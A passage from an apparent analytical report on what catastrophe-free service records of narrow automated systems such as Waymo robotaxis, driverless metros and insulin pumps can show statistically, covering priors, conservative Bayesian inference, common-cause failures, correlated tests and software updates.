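The flat prior is not neutral either, because it makes a rate between one and two catastrophes per system-year as probable as a rate between zero and one. Anyone familiar with trains or insulin pumps would think the lower range far more probable. If the record contained many catastrophes, the choice of prior would hardly affect the estimate, but with none, the estimate depends heavily on it.

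### A fleet that outgrows its record

The 50% and 90% figures in the table depend on future exposure relative to past exposure. A fleet of constant size that has run for ten years takes another ten years to double its exposure, while a fast-growing fleet can double its exposure in months.

With its planned 20,000 cars, Waymo would add another 4,500 copy-years, as many as its first 4,500, in less than three months, and nine times as many in about two years. An analyst who used the flat prior and counted copy-years would have to put the probability of a first catastrophe at 50% within those three months and 90% within the two years. The Jeffreys prior gives 29% and 68%.

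These forecasts are far too pessimistic for a car crash that kills 100 people. The formula contains nothing about cars, and it would give the same 50% for a meteorite hitting a Waymo. It would also have predicted Waymo's record poorly. After updating on the company's 74,000 driverless miles from 2020, the flat prior would have implied a chance of about 1 in 3,700 of the clean record from then until June 2026, and the Jeffreys prior a chance of about 1 in 60. The sensible response is to drop these priors, because ordinary knowledge of roads already made such high rates unbelievable.

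The warning about growth still holds with a better prior, because a larger fleet with the same rate per car has more catastrophes per year. Counting in design-years makes the warning weaker. Waymo will add only 1.5 design-years to its six by the end of 2027, so the chance of a first catastrophe by then is 20% with the flat prior and 11% with the Jeffreys prior. However, design-years ignore the size of the fleet.

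Predictive probabilities also suggest a way to manage growth, which *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes for airliners. The paper notes that the Airbus A320 family had flown over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might supply only a thousand. Confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service, is enough to begin, without confidence in the whole life of the aircraft type. Those six months of operation then support a larger fleet for the next six.

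*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a calculation for autonomous vehicles. It defines the confidence horizon as how much more a fleet can operate before the chance of an accident reaches an agreed limit. Safe operation extends the horizon, but in calendar time the horizon grows more slowly for a growing fleet than for one of constant size. The paper uses more cautious priors, but the flat prior also shows the effect. If the limit is a 10% chance of a first catastrophe, the horizon is one-ninth of the past exposure. For Waymo's 4,500 copy-years, the horizon is 500 copy-years, which 4,000 cars would use up in about six weeks and 20,000 cars in nine days.

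### What 500 clean system-years change

A more realistic prior for a rare catastrophe spreads its probability evenly over orders of magnitude. Take a log-uniform prior from 0.000001 to 0.1 per system-year, which gives a 20% probability to each tenfold range. Averaging over it shows what a clean record of 500 system-years does:

| Catastrophes per system-year | Probability before | Probability after |
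|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 20% | 0.02% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 20% | 33% |

The mean rate falls roughly thirtyfold, from about 0.0087 to 0.00028, and the probability of a rate above 0.001 drops from 40% to 8%. The record is therefore useful evidence, even though its power against a rate of exactly 0.001 is only 39%. Most of the rates above 0.001 in this prior are well above it, and a clean record would have been much less likely at those rates.

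The rates in the last three rows were equally probable before we considered the record and remain nearly so afterwards, because any rate far below one in 500 makes a clean record almost certain. We therefore can't use the record to tell a system that causes a catastrophe every 20,000 years from one that causes a catastrophe every 200,000 years.

The thirtyfold fall in the mean also depends on the analyst's prior. Rates of 0.01 or more contributed about 90% of the original mean. An analyst who had already ruled out those rates would have started with a mean of 0.0011 and ended with the same 0.00028, which is only a fourfold fall. Extending the prior down to a rate of one in a billion would halve the final mean to 0.00014, and no feasible record could show which lower limit was right.

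With the original prior, the chance of a first catastrophe is 10% over the next 500 system-years and 33% over the next 4,500. With the flat prior and the same record, the chances are 50% and 90%.

The totals estimated for actual systems change the results less than the illustrative 500 design-years. The strict total of six design-years lowers the mean rate from 0.0087 to 0.0068 and the probability of a rate above 0.001 from 40% to 37%. The middle total of 220 design-years, most of it from driverless metros, lowers them to 0.00058 and 15%. An analyst who accepts metros as evidence about narrow AI therefore learns a substantial amount from the record about how often a design causes a catastrophe, while one who counts only Waymo learns almost nothing.

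### Strong confidence needs strong prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose failure could crash an aircraft or a train, where the target might be one failure in a billion hours. They asked what an observer must already believe for a feasible test to be convincing.

In their example, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the software has passed a test of a thousand hours. Setting the predictive formula equal to one half gives

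((b + 1,000)/(b + 1,000 + 1,000,000))^a = 1/2.

Any solution needs a to be greater than about 0.1003. With a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, the observer gave the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, that chance was 49.9%, so in both cases almost none of the final 50% came from the test.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that high confidence after a modest test has to come mostly from the prior. Such confidence can still be rational, but the prior has to be justified, and they insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation. They considered good engineering practice, redundant versions of a program and formal proof, among other sources, and judged that each could support only limited claims. Combining them with a long failure-free test would help, though not dramatically.

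One of these foundations closely resembles the appeal to the past safety of narrow systems. Suppose a development method has produced n products and all n were successful, meaning that each met its safety requirement. If the products are independent, share the same chance of success and an observer starts with a flat prior on that chance, the probability that the next product succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

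After one success, the estimated probability that the next design meets the requirement is 2/3, and after eight it is 9/10. For the 17 driverless car and metro designs in the middle total, it would be 18/19, or about 95%. At that rate, if an exemption encouraged developers to release 100 new designs, we would expect about five to fail to meet the requirement.

Even the 95% is optimistic, because the formula requires each past design to have been a success, and a design that has run for a few years without a catastrophe may still have an unacceptable catastrophe rate. The formula also treats the next design as another draw from the same population. Littlewood and Strigini doubted this assumption for software because nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They asked, for instance, whether building an automatic landing system for an aircraft is similar to building its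 flight control system. A metro and an automated chemical plant seem to differ at least as much as those two systems do.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after two decades and found its basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of one in ten million demands, while the system for a proposed new British reactor needed one in a billion. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but it was then uncertain whether the simulator and the program that judged its results could be trusted. They were disappointed that industry had collected so little evidence on how well its recommended practices worked.

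They would have put more emphasis on confidence in a claim, as distinct from the claim itself. They also said they had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other writers had cited them for such a limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They called it absurd to think that the same limit applies to every system. A national air traffic control network and a few lines of code that shut down a reactor allow very different amounts of evidence.

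### Whether a prior should be cautious

Even when the prior matters this much, Robert Winkler, James Smith and Dennis Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it should candidly reflect everything the analyst knows. They oppose choosing a pessimistic prior for safety's sake and would leave caution for the decision itself.

Winkler and his co-authors' main example is a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has been given to 167 patients without such a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. But a doctor would hardly have thought the new dye so risky before seeing these results. Winkler and his co-authors suppose that the doctor expected the same average risk as before, 0.15%, and was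 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. They fit a Beta distribution, the usual counterpart of the Gamma for separate trials, to these two judgements. After the 167 patients, the distribution's mean is 0.022% and its 95% upper bound is 0.11%.

The two bounds differ sixteenfold even though they come from the same patients. The prior fitted for the lower one is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Its mean and 95% point match the doctor's judgements, but its median is about one in 700 million, which implies even odds that the new dye is roughly a million times safer than the old one, or more. The doctor never expressed this belief. It came from the shape of the curve, and it is a large part of why the final estimate is so low. The example supports using real knowledge, but it also shows that a formula chosen for convenience can add information that nobody has.

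Winkler and his co-authors make a stronger point, that overestimating one risk out of caution can mean underestimating another. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and no false positive had yet occurred. The rule of three gave a "conservative" upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for that rate. Since the disorder affected only one baby in 250,000, that bound implied a chance below 2% that Casey had it. A prior based on expert advice gave a mean false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raised her chance to 5.3%.

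The same could happen with narrow systems. A regulator choosing between automated and manual insulin dosing might use the upper bound for the new system and the average for the old, and so keep the more dangerous method in use. Assuming a high rate is cautious only if refusing the system carries no serious risks.

Quigley and colleagues use the formula 2/(5n) to avoid both an elaborate prior and a worst-case estimate. Their estimate of 0.4/T is close to the Jeffreys mean of 0.5/T. It is a reasonable single number for comparing options, provided that readers also see how uncertain it is.

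### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference goes back to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. An assessor states only a few prior beliefs that evidence can support, such as being 90% sure that a rate is below some target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, so the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer after taking the record into account.

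Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to deaths in autonomous cars. Suppose the engineers aim for a rate ε and the assessor has prior confidence θ that they achieved it. The claim to be tested is that the rate is no higher than some limit p, which is less strict than ε. For a clean record, the worst prior has just two points:

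- It places probability θ exactly at ε, so that a system that met its target only just did so.
- It places the remaining 1 − θ barely above p, where a system fails the claim but is still as likely as possible to have produced a clean record.

Comparing the chances of a clean record at these two points gives a simple result in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false:

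final odds = θ/(1 − θ) × exp((p − ε)T).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence in the target, the cars must drive 69 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, they must drive 476 million. The RAND calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million. With 50% prior confidence, the conservative method gives about 273 million, so whether it requires more or fewer miles than the RAND calculation depends almost entirely on the assessor's prior confidence.

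They suggest basing that belief on simulations and on simple safety subsystems that can stop the car and don't depend on machine learning. Engineers can check such subsystems by conventional means. It's unclear whether this can justify 90% confidence in a rate a hundred times better than that of human drivers, and Zhao and colleagues say that supporting sufficiently strong beliefs is an unsolved problem. Their method also can't support a claim stricter than the target, however many clean miles the cars drive.

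The method requires many more miles if a death occurs. After one death, with 90% prior confidence in the target, it takes 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a flat prior.

The same formula works for the illustrative record. Let the target be 0.0001 catastrophes per system-year and the claim be that the rate is at most 0.001:

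| Prior confidence in the target | Confidence in the claim after 500 clean system-years | Clean system-years needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 61% | 3,300 |
| 90% | 93% | 830 |

Someone who reports 93% confidence in narrow systems after this record should therefore also report the 90% they started with. Otherwise, readers will attribute to the record confidence that came from somewhere else. With the middle total of 220 design-years, the 90% would rise only to 92%.

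These worst cases are harsh. The log-uniform prior gives a 40% probability to rates of 0.0001 or less, and after 500 clean system-years it gives 92% confidence that the rate is at most 0.001. If an assessor states only the 40%, the conservative method gives 51% confidence in the same limit. The difference comes entirely from the other 60%, which the log-uniform prior spreads over a wide range and the worst prior puts just above 0.001. A system with a rate just above the limit fails the claim but is scarcely more dangerous than one that barely passes. For a decision about harm, the average rate may therefore be more useful than confidence in a sharp limit.

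Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior depends on the question. An analyst who reuses the worst prior for one question to answer another will be too optimistic. In the first row of the table, the prior that is worst for confidence gives a mean rate of about 0.0009 after the clean record, while the prior that is worst for the mean gives 0.0023.

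*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares the conservative method with a flat prior on a different question, the chance that software will handle its next tasks correctly. To be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks, an assessor with a flat prior needs to see 4,602 handled without failure. An assessor using the conservative method needs to see about 47,000, roughly ten times as many, because the method doesn't rely on the exact shape of the prior, even though the assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with the same flat prior. Salako and Muhammad stress that the result is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs and the statistical model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows, for example, that if the tests might be correlated,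 further successes can eventually reduce the worst-case confidence.

The quality of the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can intervene when a car is about to do something unsafe. If the log shows that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, even using the data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Adding near misses to a record without catastrophes is likely to raise the same problem.

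Conservative methods can also limit how much a record from one setting counts in another. The argument from the record relies on evidence from another setting whenever an exemption covers systems or uses with no service record of their own. In an example from the 2020 paper, a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death moves to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing to support the same claim. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles there, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor had a separate reason to trust the car in the first city but has only the comparison between cities to rely on in the second.

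*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a milder example, in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter situations and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand winter situations without a failure then count for about as much as 120 in summer. Added to 200 summer situations without a failure, they raise the worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot resolve the remaining doubt about whether winter is a fair guide to summer.

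## Correcting for shared designs and changing software

The formula exp(−λT) is unreliable when copies share faults and when developers change the software. Analysts can correct for both problems, at least roughly, but the corrections usually make the record weaker evidence of safety.

### Separate rates for copies and designs

A single robotaxi might cause a disaster by blocking a tunnel, or a faulty update might make the whole fleet malfunction at once. Engineers call the second case a common-cause failure, in which one fault or outside event makes many copies fail together.

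The two hazards need separate rates. Let λ₁ be the rate at which copies cause catastrophes on their own, per copy-year, and let λ₂ be the rate at which a whole design causes them, per design-year. Over C copy-years and D design-years, the expected number of catastrophes is λ₁C + λ₂D, so

P(no catastrophe) = exp(−λ₁C − λ₂D).

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on λ₁C + λ₂D after a clean record is 3, so λ₁ can be at most 3/C and λ₂ at most 3/D.

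Suppose 3,000 cars run one design for three years without a catastrophe. They accumulate 9,000 car-years but only three design-years. The bound on λ₁ is about 0.00033 per car-year, while the bound on λ₂ is 1 per design-year, so the record is compatible with a shared fault that causes a catastrophe every year on average. Here is what happens when the record grows in different ways:

| Clean record | Car-years | Design-years | Bound on λ₁ per car-year | Bound on λ₂ per design-year |
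|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cars, one design, 3 years | 9,000 | 3 | 0.00033 | 1 |
| 30,000 cars, one design, 3 years | 90,000 | 3 | 0.000033 | 1 |
| 3,000 cars, ten independent designs, 3 years | 9,000 | 30 | 0.00033 | 0.1 |
| 3,000 cars, one design, 30 years | 90,000 | 30 | 0.000033 | 0.1 |

The bound on shared faults falls as independent designs are added, but not as more cars of the same design are added. An analyst who counted each of the 3,000 cars as a separate system would report 9,000 system-years and power above 99.9% to detect a rate of 0.001 catastrophes per system-year. If catastrophes instead come from a shared fault, at a rate of 0.001 per design-year, the true power is 0.3%.

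If the company expands to 30,000 cars after its three clean years, the bound on λ₁ allows ten catastrophes a year instead of one. The bound on λ₂ still allows one, but each could now involve ten times as many cars. A shared fault that would have killed 30 people in the small fleet might kill 300 in the large one, which would put it over the threshold of 100 deaths. The early years of a small fleet are therefore weak evidence even about shared faults.

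### Three common-cause failures

The following three cases show how quickly one cause can affect many copies of a system, including copies that had worked well until then. None was a superhuman AI catastrophe, and none is known to have killed anywhere near 100 people.

On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States broke down for about nine hours, and about half of attempted calls failed. A switch in New York developed a minor fault, reset itself within seconds and signalled to neighbouring switches that it was back. A month earlier, AT&T had installed new software on all 114 switches. One misplaced instruction in it could crash a switch if two messages arrived within about a hundredth of a second of each other. The neighbours crashed, reset and sent out the same signals, which crashed other switches. Each switch had a backup processor, but it ran the same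 software.

An update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software for Windows caused a much larger failure on 19 July 2024. The update made the program look for a 21st piece of data where only 20 existed, and the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Many could not restart to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, in some cases over several days. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of large American companies at $5.4 billion. Some estimates of the worldwide damage reach $10 billion, which would meet the inventory's financial threshold. The inventory leaves out security software, and anyone who adds its long service to the record has to consider adding this outage too.

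The third case involves the driverless cars that supply the strict total. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m., according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a backlog formed because so many cars asked for confirmation at once. Cars waiting in the road for answers added to the congestion.

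At the peak of the outage, the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The cars eventually drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the others. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, and one car can stop several times.

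Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, described the episode in Fortune (2025) as a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. This distinction makes little difference to an estimate of λ₂, because the cars shared a queue for human help and its failure affected them all at once. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how many remote workers the company has per car. An outsider would need that number to judge how easily the queue could fail again.

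Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard for a company that handles each car independently.

According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional outage, so the cars don't need to request help at dark traffic lights. This probably removes the weakness that caused the backlog. But a mistaken instruction sent this way would also reach every car.

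Regulators already treat cars with the same software as a single system when something goes wrong. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department issued the order in November 2026. The company linked the order to encounters with construction zones on one highway. Applying the lesson from those encounters to the whole fleet makes sense because every car might react to a construction zone in the same way. For the same reason, thousands of cars passing through construction zones safely don't provide thousands of independent pieces of evidence.

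### Applying the two rates to the inventory

A single metro train could kill 100 people, so the 40,000 train-years in the inventory count, and they limit λ₁ to about 0.000075 per train-year. With 3,000 trains in service, a rate at that limit would mean one such accident about every four years.

For driverless cars and insulin pumps, λ₂ matters more. The 20 design-years of driverless cars limit λ₂ to 15% a year per design, so the eight designs together could cause slightly more than one catastrophe a year. The 50 design-years of insulin delivery limit it to 6%, so its eight designs together could cause about one catastrophe every two years. Pooling cars with metros lowers the limit for a car design to 1.4%, but most of the improvement comes from assuming that a robotaxi is no more likely to receive a disastrous update than a train on a closed track.

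Even these counts may be too high, because separately developed designs can share faults. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran each through a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. If one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a difficult one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. Engineers therefore can't multiply the failure rates of two versions to get the chance that both fail.

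Driverless cars from different companies use similar sensors and learning methods, and they face the same outside events, such as a citywide power cut that darkens the traffic lights. In November 2026, Waymo suspended its entire Bay Area service because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The same storm would have tested any other company's cars on those roads. If the eight designs had enough in common to count as only four, the bound on λ₂ would double to 30%.

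The correction matters most for trading algorithms, which supply most of the broad total. A $10 billion loss would have to spread from firm to firm, so the system that fails is the whole market. By the inventory's dating, modern automated markets have a record of about 26 years, which gives a bound of roughly 12% a year for the market. Dividing that figure among 200 firms gives the bound of 0.06% per design-year. This second bound is misleading for a new trading program because it holds only if every program contributes equally to the danger and a newcomer wouldn't change how the others behave.

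### Why the average hides the worst design

A bound from pooled design-years limits only the average rate, and some designs may be far more dangerous than average. Suppose 100 designs have each run for three years. Ninety-nine have a catastrophe rate of 0.01% a year, and one has a rate of 10% a year. The whole group has about a 72% chance of a clean record. If the record is clean, an analyst who pooled the 300 design-years would report an upper bound of 1% a year. That bound is correct for the average rate, about 0.1%, but the worst design's rate is ten times the bound.

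Up to ten of the 100 designs could each have a rate of 0.1 catastrophes a year before the chance of a clean record fell to 5%. The only direct evidence about any one design is its own three years, which give an upper bound of one catastrophe a year. The other 297 of the 300 design-years help only if the designs resemble each other in whatever makes them dangerous.

Long service by old designs is also weaker evidence about new ones than it appears. Suppose 10% of designs cause catastrophes at a rate of 0.1 per year and the rest are safe. If a design has run for ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 4%. A design that enters service tomorrow still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, however long the older ones have run. An exemption for narrow systems would mostly benefit designs that don't exist yet, so regulators need to know what share of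 new designs are dangerous.

Estimating that share takes evidence from many designs. Zhao, Littlewood and their co-authors describe each program as a random draw from all the programs a given development process could produce. Watching one program for longer shows how reliable it is, but learning about the process requires many programs. Even then, a long run without failures doesn't prove that any of those programs was free of faults.

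Statisticians can handle this with a two-stage model. It assumes that the failure rates of similar systems come from one distribution and uses the systems' failure records to estimate its shape. The nuclear industry has used such models. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, raise two objections. The analyst must supply a prior over the possible shapes, which is even harder than supplying one for a single rate. The analyst must also show that the systems are similar enough to be modeled together, the same difficulty that Littlewood and Strigini raised about judging a new program by earlier ones.

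### When passing more tests lowers confidence

Successive tests of a single copy can also be correlated. If the test inputs are all easy, or if a faulty checking program misses every failure, a system can pass any number of tests without being reliable. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor who only suspects such a problem can include that suspicion in the calculation.

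Their model has two unknowns. One is x, the probability that the system fails on a random demand, and the other, here called s, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of passing all of n tests is

(1 − x) × (1 − x(1 − s)/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

If s equals x, the tests are independent and the formula becomes (1 − x)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. If s is 1, every test has the same result as the first, and the chance of passing them all is 1 − x, however many there are. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

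Salako and Zhao combine this model with conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. The following table applies their method to the claim that a program fails on at most one demand in 10,000, for an assessor who is 90% confident that it fails on at most one in 100,000. In the third and fourth columns, the assessor also gives a 1% probability to positive correlation between the tests.

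| Tests passed | Certain that tests are independent | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, and the 90% is confidence in a fault-free program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 99.9% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 82% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 99% |

In the third column, confidence rises at first and then falls sharply, although the program never fails. This happens because a program with one failure per 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million tests. Seeing no failures is so improbable that the assessor has to take seriously the other explanation, that the program is unreliable and the tests can't reveal it.

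This cannot happen if the program might contain no faults at all. A fault-free program passes every test with certainty, so a perfect record never counts against it, as the last column shows. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a companion paper, calculates the level at which confidence then settles. If θ is the prior confidence that the program is fault-free, φ is the prior probability of positive correlation and b is the failure probability in the claim, the limit is

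θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ).

With the numbers in the table, this limit is 98.9%. More tests of the same kind cannot raise confidence above it, because they cannot show whether the program passes because it is perfect or because the test is useless.

The condition is plausible for a simple system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The companion paper considers it unrealistic for autonomous vehicles, whose software depends on machine learning and performs a complex task. In one of the paper's examples, a system has passed 100,000 tests and certainly has some faults. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the system's failure probability is 0.000047. If the assessor instead assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

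The prior in the table places the whole 90% at exactly one failure in 100,000. A smoother prior delays the collapse, because very low failure rates can explain a longer clean record. But Salako and Zhao started with smooth priors and proved that worst-case confidence still eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives some probability to positive correlation and none to perfection. A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the tests can detect failures and that one result doesn't simply repeat the last. Later successes then carry more weight, though the assessor needs many more of them.

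For the record of narrow systems, the size of the effect depends on the unit counted. The middle total of 220 design-years raised the conservative assessor's confidence only from 90% to about 92%. With so short a record, a 1% doubt about whether design-years are independent lowers that figure by just 0.2 percentage points. The doubt would matter a great deal if someone counted Waymo's half a trillion decisions as half a trillion passed tests, because in a record that long even a tiny suspicion of correlation outweighs everything else.

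### Updates and the age of evidence

Salako and Zhao note that their model can't represent software updates, which may remove or add faults. After an update, the existing record describes the old version, so it remains useful only if there is reason to think the new version is similar enough to the old one.

The most useful assumption is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version ran for T₁ years at catastrophe rate λ_old, and the new one has run for T₂ years at rate λ_new ≤ λ_old, the chance of a clean record is at most exp(−λ_new(T₁ + T₂)). The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/(T₁ + T₂) on the new version's rate, so all the old service counts. Without the assumption, only T₂ counts. Waymo's six design-years give a bound of 0.5 catastrophes a year if no update since 2020 has raised the rate. If only the last six months count, the bound is 6 a year.

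The assumption has to hold for catastrophes in particular. An update can fix ten common faults that cause minor crashes and introduce one rare fault that affects the whole fleet. The crash statistics would then improve while the risk of a catastrophe rose. AT&T's new software was meant to speed up message processing in its switches, but it also introduced a fault that people could not have predicted from the network's earlier reliability.

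Every update in the chain also has to be no worse than the version before it. If an assessor is 98% confident of this for each update, and a design has had three updates a year for six years, the assessor can be only about 70% confident that it holds for all 18, assuming the doubts are independent. An assessor can instead measure exposure in updates. The eight insulin designs have had about 144 updates without a known catastrophe, which limits the chance of one to about 2% per update. At 24 updates a year across the eight designs, that limit still allows about one catastrophe every two years.

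Regulators already rely on versions of the assumption. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, one route to market for medical devices in the United States requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before. They show how much depends on the assessor's confidence in such a claim. If the old system is known to fail with probability p on each demand, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the expected failure probability of the new one could be as high as

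1 − (1 − p)c.

With p at 0.0001 and c at 99%, this is about 1%, a hundred times the old figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt that the new system is as good as the old one, because in the worst case a system that isn't as good fails every time. A few successful tests of the new system would rule out this extreme case, but it shows that the old record can't support a strong claim about a new version unless someone has examined what changed.

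Even certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one doesn't justify using the old system's distribution as a prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues found that this gives optimistic predictions once the new system has passed some tests. Suppose, for example, that the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one demand in ten. The new system is perfect if the old one is, and otherwise fails on one demand in 1,000, so it is never worse. After 100 successful tests, the old distribution implies an expected failure probability of about one in 380,000, but the correct figure for the new system is about one in 2,100. The figures differ because 100 successes practically rule out a failure rate of one in ten but are only weak evidence against a rate of one in 1,000.

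*Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) observes that changes in how people use a system cause the same difficulty. This happens when a robotaxi service expands from city streets to freeways, even if its software stays the same.

### What the operating log has to contain

To separate a system's service under old software from its service under new software, an analyst needs to know which version was running. In their August 2026 paper on a driverless car's safety monitor, Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores the software version, the driving conditions and the inputs each time the monitor makes a decision. The assessor then uses only decisions that one version made in one kind of situation, such as dry city streets by day. The paper's results apply only between significant updates or changes in driving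 conditions.

If the monitor has never failed, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions for 95% confidence whether or not the log records types of failure. But if the monitor first fails after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger needs roughly 10 trillion more to regain that confidence. An assessor who ignores the distinction would ask for about a thousandth as many. With weaker prior knowledge about how often each type occurs, no number would be enough.

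A record without failures is therefore less sensitive to missing detail, if there really were none. Salako and Muhammad assume that someone has classified every decision correctly, which can be hard. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, an analyst has to simulate what the car would have done without braking to decide whether braking was necessary. The public record of driverless cars contains much less detail. Waymo breaks down its published mileage by area but not by software version, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 271.3 million miles the current software has driven.

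## Testing the claim that narrow systems cannot cause catastrophes

The estimates so far assume that the catastrophe rate is above zero. A defender of narrow systems could make the stronger claim that a system built for one task cannot cause a catastrophe. If so, the rate would be zero, and we should expect a record without catastrophes.

Being narrow does not prevent a system from causing a catastrophe. MCAS had a single task but contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, because it controlled the aircraft's stabiliser. Limiting the number of tasks a system performs doesn't limit the power of the equipment it controls. But MCAS was not superhuman, so the rate of catastrophes could still be zero for narrow systems that outperform people. No known catastrophe contradicts this more limited claim. The remaining question is how strongly the absence of catastrophes supports a rate of zero over a small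 positive rate.

### How strongly a clean record favours zero

The Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the record is under one hypothesis than under another. If the rate is zero, a clean record is certain. If the rate is λ, its probability over T system-years is exp(−λT). Dividing 1 by that probability gives

Bayes factor = exp(λT).

If the alternative to a zero rate is 0.001 catastrophes per system-year, 500 system-years without a catastrophe favor zero by a factor of 1.65. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should end with 62% confidence in zero. A factor of 10, which would raise that confidence to 91%, requires about 2,300 system-years without a catastrophe.

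Someone who rejects the claim need not believe in one particular rate of catastrophe, and may spread the probability over many. To test the claim against that view, the prior has to put some probability on a rate of exactly zero. The priors used earlier for a positive rate put none there, so no record could ever support a rate of exactly zero. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea of giving a general law its own share of prior probability to articles by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys from 1919 to 1923. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that combined probability on a single value with a smooth curve.

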